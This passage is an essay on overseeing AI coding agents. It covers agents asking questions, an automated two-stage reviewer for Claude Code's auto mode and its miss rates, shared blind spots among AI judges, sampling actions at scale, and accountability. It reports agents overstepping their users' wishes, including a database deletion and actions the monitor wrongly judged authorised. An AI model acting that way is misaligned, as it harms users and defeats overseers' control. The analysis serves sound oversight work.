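An agent could save its user's attention by asking for help only when it is unsure. Claude Code already stops to ask questions more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops, it offers a choice between approaches. These questions can draw out tacit knowledge that a permission request usually can't, such as a preference the user never thought to state.

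Having an agent ask a person when it is unsure protects only against mistakes that the agent suspects. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database guessed instead of asking. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, and a review by Rathnayake (2026) finds that agents in several fields often struggle to tell when to pause or involve a person.

An automated reviewer can check an agent's actions whether or not the agent has doubts about them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that works in two stages. A model first quickly judges whether to allow each potentially risky action, erring towards blocking. If its answer is to block, it reviews the action again, this time writing out its reasoning. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

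In Anthropic's tests, the full process blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by mistake and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. At these rates, the 1,000 actions in the earlier example would produce about three missed harmful actions and four false alarms, which is about as good as the attentive person. But the 17% is based on only nine missed actions. The 52 actions also include only cases that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so they leave out any that nobody noticed.

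In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly decided that the user had authorised it. Users have an advantage here because they know what they meant by "clean up the PR". Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Adding automated reviewers may not help much if, like the critics discussed earlier, they share blind spots. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges that was worth about two independent votes. Automated reviewers also look for different things from people. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that over 95% of AI reviewers' comments on code were about defects or improvements, while people also commented on testing and understanding and passed on knowledge to colleagues. Adopting the AI reviewers' suggestions increased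 the code's size and complexity more than adopting people's suggestions did. A team that replaced all its human reviewers might catch more bugs but end up with code that fewer people understand.

### Thousands of agents, and who answers for them

People can't check every action once a company runs many agents. At 30 seconds a check, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day needs its own full-time reviewer. A company with 1,000 such agents would need more than 1,000 reviewers, or just over 100 if software sent them only the riskiest tenth of the actions.

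Checking a random sample of actions takes much less work than checking them all, because the precision of the estimate depends on the size of the sample rather than the number of agents. If the true rate of harmful actions is 2%, a careful check of 1,000 random actions will usually give an estimate between about 1% and 3%, whether the company runs ten agents or 10,000. Sampling can show that agents are getting worse, but preventing a particular harmful deletion still requires automated review and enforced limits on what the agents can do.

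Involving a person may still make sense even if software makes fewer mistakes. When an agent wrongly refuses a customer's refund, the customer may want someone who can explain the decision, reverse it and answer for it. Some laws also require human involvement. According to Mitchell and colleagues, under the EU's AI Act, effective human oversight is a main safeguard and overseers should be able to intervene and override a system.

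That argument doesn't require someone to approve every action. A manager can be accountable for where the company uses an agent, what limits it sets and how it responds to errors, if the manager has the authority to change these things. But an employee who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day may take the blame for actions they had no real chance to understand. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues say the usual lists and summaries of an agent's steps create "an illusion of accountability".

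When a decision takes away someone's job or medical treatment, for example, they may reasonably want a person to consider their case, even if an automated decision would be more accurate on average. Their objection is about how people should be treated, so a lower error rate doesn't resolve it. This is a reason to give a reviewer enough time and knowledge to reach a different decision, which a company can do for a few important cases but not for every command an agent runs.
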